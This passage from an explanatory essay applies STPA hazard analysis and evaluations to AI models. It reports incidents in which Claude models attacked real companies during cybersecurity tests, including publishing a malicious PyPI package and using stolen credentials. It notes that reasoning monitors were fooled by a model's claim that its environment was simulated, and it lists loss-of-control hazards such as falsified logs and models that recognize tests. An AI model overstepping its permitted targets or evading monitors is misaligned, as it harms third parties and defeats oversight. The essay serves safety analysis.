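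It also gives a weaker explanation than an ordinary STPA would. The drone's analysts learned that wind was correlated with failure, but they had no faulty rule to rewrite and could only ask for more training in wind. They acknowledge that they can find correlations without fully understanding the network's decisions, that their tests may miss rare cases, and that the simulation may differ from a real forest. A tested wind limit is still useful because it gives the drone an operational design domain, which an operator can enforce with a weather forecast and an anemometer.

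### Evaluations as test-driving

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, have no such domain. The same model may answer a legal question, write software, and then run it on a company's computers. Before releasing a model, developers run two main kinds of *evaluations*. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. A behaviour evaluation measures what it tends to do, for example whether it stays within its instructions when a task is hard.

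Like any other test, a capability evaluation is better at showing danger than at ruling it out. If a model breaks into a network during the evaluation, the developer knows that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

Behaviour evaluations resemble test-driving. The developer puts the model through many situations, counts the bad outcomes, changes the training and tests again. OpenAI built one such evaluation after an incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a broader simulation based on more than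 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

These are large improvements on known problems, but they are little evidence that the system is free of other kinds. If some other dangerous behaviour occurred once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 54,000 tasks would have a 58% chance of missing it, even if the test tasks were typical of real ones. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A test is also less representative of ordinary use if the model recognizes it as a test. OpenAI reports in its November 2026 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

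Evaluations have two advantages over test-driving. Developers can run thousands of them in a day, and they can recreate a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one. Evaluations should also be safe for everyone, but some endangered people in 2026.

### When the simulation was real

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes conditions that all four had in common:

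- The prompt told the model that it had no access to the internet.
- A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.
- The prompt did not say which systems belonged to the exercise.
- The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released products, as is usual in such tests.

The danger came from combining an open connection with a prompt that didn't list the permitted targets. Closing the connection would have kept the model from reaching any outside company, and listing the targets would at least have given it an instruction that ruled out the others. In STPA terms, the model had wrong information about its surroundings because its instructions contradicted its network settings. An analyst who asked what would happen if the prompt was false could have derived the constraint that the test environment must block every connection to outside systems, regardless of the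 prompt. Someone would then have had to check the connection before each run. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept referring to a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that diagnosis in September, mainly because of what Claude Mythos 5 had done. The model had registered an account with PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

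Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to take those outputs as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

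Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A list of permitted targets would probably have helped Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5.

The incidents therefore had two kinds of cause, a contradictory test setup and a model that behaved badly in it. Isolation can't be the only remedy either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the institute had deliberately given it access for a test.

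An average across test runs would have given little warning. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of those six. The behaviour was rare because the runs seldom produced the situation that led to it. When Anthropic recreated that situation, using a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so in roughly 30% of attempts. Anthropic is cautious about how well this simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet.

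Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, but they do now. As with the robot's two sensors in the rain, this condition is quick to test once somebody has thought of it.

The investigation also found a common-cause failure. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated, so the reasoning that accompanied the attack also defeated the protection against it. But the same trial showed that the cyberattack classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents.

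Anthropic was investigating its own product, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's revised account is less flattering to the company than its first, which is some reason to trust it.

### Applying STPA to loss of control

In AI safety, *loss of control* usually means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Because STPA treats every accident as a failure of control, several researchers have applied it to this danger. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) imagine an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag planned bombings. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. In one unsafe control action, the human overseers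 take a failing agent out of operation too late.

One possible cause is that the overseers miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples. They may also depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using it despite its mistakes. Or the agent might predict which of its decisions the overseers will check, and follow instructions only in those. More generally, Barrett and colleagues warn that an authority may relax its safety rules after a period without accidents because it mistakes good luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary.

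Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a more familiar system, an AI company whose own staff use a coding agent. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents. Of their six losses, they concentrated on two: the loss of proprietary information, and the loss of human control over the company's software and infrastructure. In simplified form, the eight hazards are:

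- H-1: The AI has more technical permissions than its task needs.
- H-2: The company uses the AI's output without an effective independent check.
- H-3: Automated filters alone decide which monitoring data people see.
- H-4: The safeguards do not match what the AI can actually do.
- H-5: The AI's task goes beyond the uses that the company has validated.
- H-6: The AI acts faster than its overseers can notice and intervene.
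- H-7: The AI influences the tests, monitors or training data that people use to judge it.
- H-8: The company can no longer safely shut the AI down or undo its changes.

A safety team's command to stop an AI agent is an unsafe control action if it comes too late, after the agent has produced harmful output. This can happen without any component failing. The team may recognize the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning may sit in a queue. If the output is code, automated systems may also have pulled it in before the command arrives.

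The paper traces this late command to H-4, among other hazards. Inverting H-4 gives the constraint that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The constraint from H-6 addresses the delay more directly by requiring the overseers to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the AI can carry it out. If they can't, the company has to slow the AI down or hold back its output until they catch up.

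Public documents suggest that about half an hour can pass between the end of an interaction and a human review. If an agent runs one command every ten seconds, an invented but modest rate, it could run 180 more before the review. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the delay, but probably not to ten seconds. A company that takes the constraint seriously therefore has to hold dangerous commands for approval or block them automatically.

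Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods and found problems that no test of the model alone would reveal. When a company upgrades its model overnight, its monitors are still adjusted to the old one. As the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, reviewers come to judge its later work by its own habits. The public documents name an official who may approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the authority to restrict its use again.

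These hazards are plausible. H-1, a system with access that its task does not require, describes a large part of what Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the month after the paper appeared. However, a hazard stated so broadly is easy to match with a later event. Carlucci and colleagues did not have the internal data to check whether their hazards occur in practice, and they expect that other analysts would produce a different list. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another instance to sort these into some thirty patterns, so the result may also reflect what language models tend to produce.

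### Can it cope with a system that looks for gaps?

Safety cases normally cover a stated use in a stated environment, and a general-purpose model has neither. An analyst can instead assess each deployment. A coding agent in a particular company has a definite set of permissions, reviewers and ways to shut it down, so the analyst can draw its control structure. This suits a hospital or a bank that adopts a model for one purpose. It helps the developer less, because millions of customers will connect the same model to systems the developer has never seen. The developer can still limit which tools the model may use and which actions need approval, but can't foresee every use.

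The lack of probabilities is a bigger gap. Catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no past rate to start from. Carlucci and colleagues add that there is no established way to divide such an event into steps with measurable probabilities, and that evaluations of how models tend to behave are too immature to supply them. They chose not to rank their hazards. STPA doesn't need probabilities to derive a constraint, because a late shutdown is worth preventing whether it happens once a year or once a century. But without them, nobody can calculate the expected risk or say when the residual risk is low enough for release.

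Developers can at least measure whether their protections work as assumed. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of exceptions to access restrictions, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Like the delivery company's count of dropped connections, these figures can show that an assumption has become false, but they can't make an unknown probability known. Some of the figures could help an attacker, so the paper recommends publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

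The method is most in doubt when an AI system searches for ways round its constraints. The lorry blocks the robot's connection by accident, so an engineer can estimate how often this happens. If three independent barriers each fail once in a hundred times, all three fail together by chance once in a million. A system that tries many routes and keeps the ones that work may find a way through all three, which would make the calculation worthless. Reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour without any malice, because it rewards whatever scores well, including the use of a loophole that the designers overlooked.

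In an essay on Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a risk analyst who had worked on loss of control for the British government points out that in most of the systems Leveson studied, the controlled machine can't influence its controllers. An AI system could in principle act on every level above it, by falsifying the logs that its operators read, sabotaging research, or influencing regulators and the public. The analyst concludes that loss of control may become a security problem, in which engineers have to expect an opponent. One of the methods that Carlucci and colleagues used alongside STPA assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions, and they acknowledge that a model that deliberately evades monitoring would violate this assumption.

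STPA is better suited to this than methods that depend on failure rates. The analyst assumes the worst case, so can add deliberate evasion as another cause. Barrett and colleagues note that STPA applies to security as well as safety. It also suggests where to put constraints. The best ones are those the AI cannot change, such as a network with no route to the outside world, which works whatever the model does. An instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it, which is another reason to prefer eliminating a hazard to relying on instructions.

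People draw up the list of scenarios, and a system more capable than they are may cause harm in a way they did not list. Barrett and colleagues point out that a chief executive can control an organization that knows far more than any one person does, and that analysts have applied STPA to such organizations. This is only mildly reassuring, because an organization consists of people, who work at human speed and can report each other. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that speed and deception may be very different in AI systems.

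Barrett and colleagues have a better reply for cases where no effective control is possible. If a team tries to draw the control structure and can't find any command that would reliably stop the system, it learns before starting construction that the system should not be built. They write that it is an open question whether STPA can describe all the ways people might lose control of a very advanced AI, and no evidence on this can exist yet.
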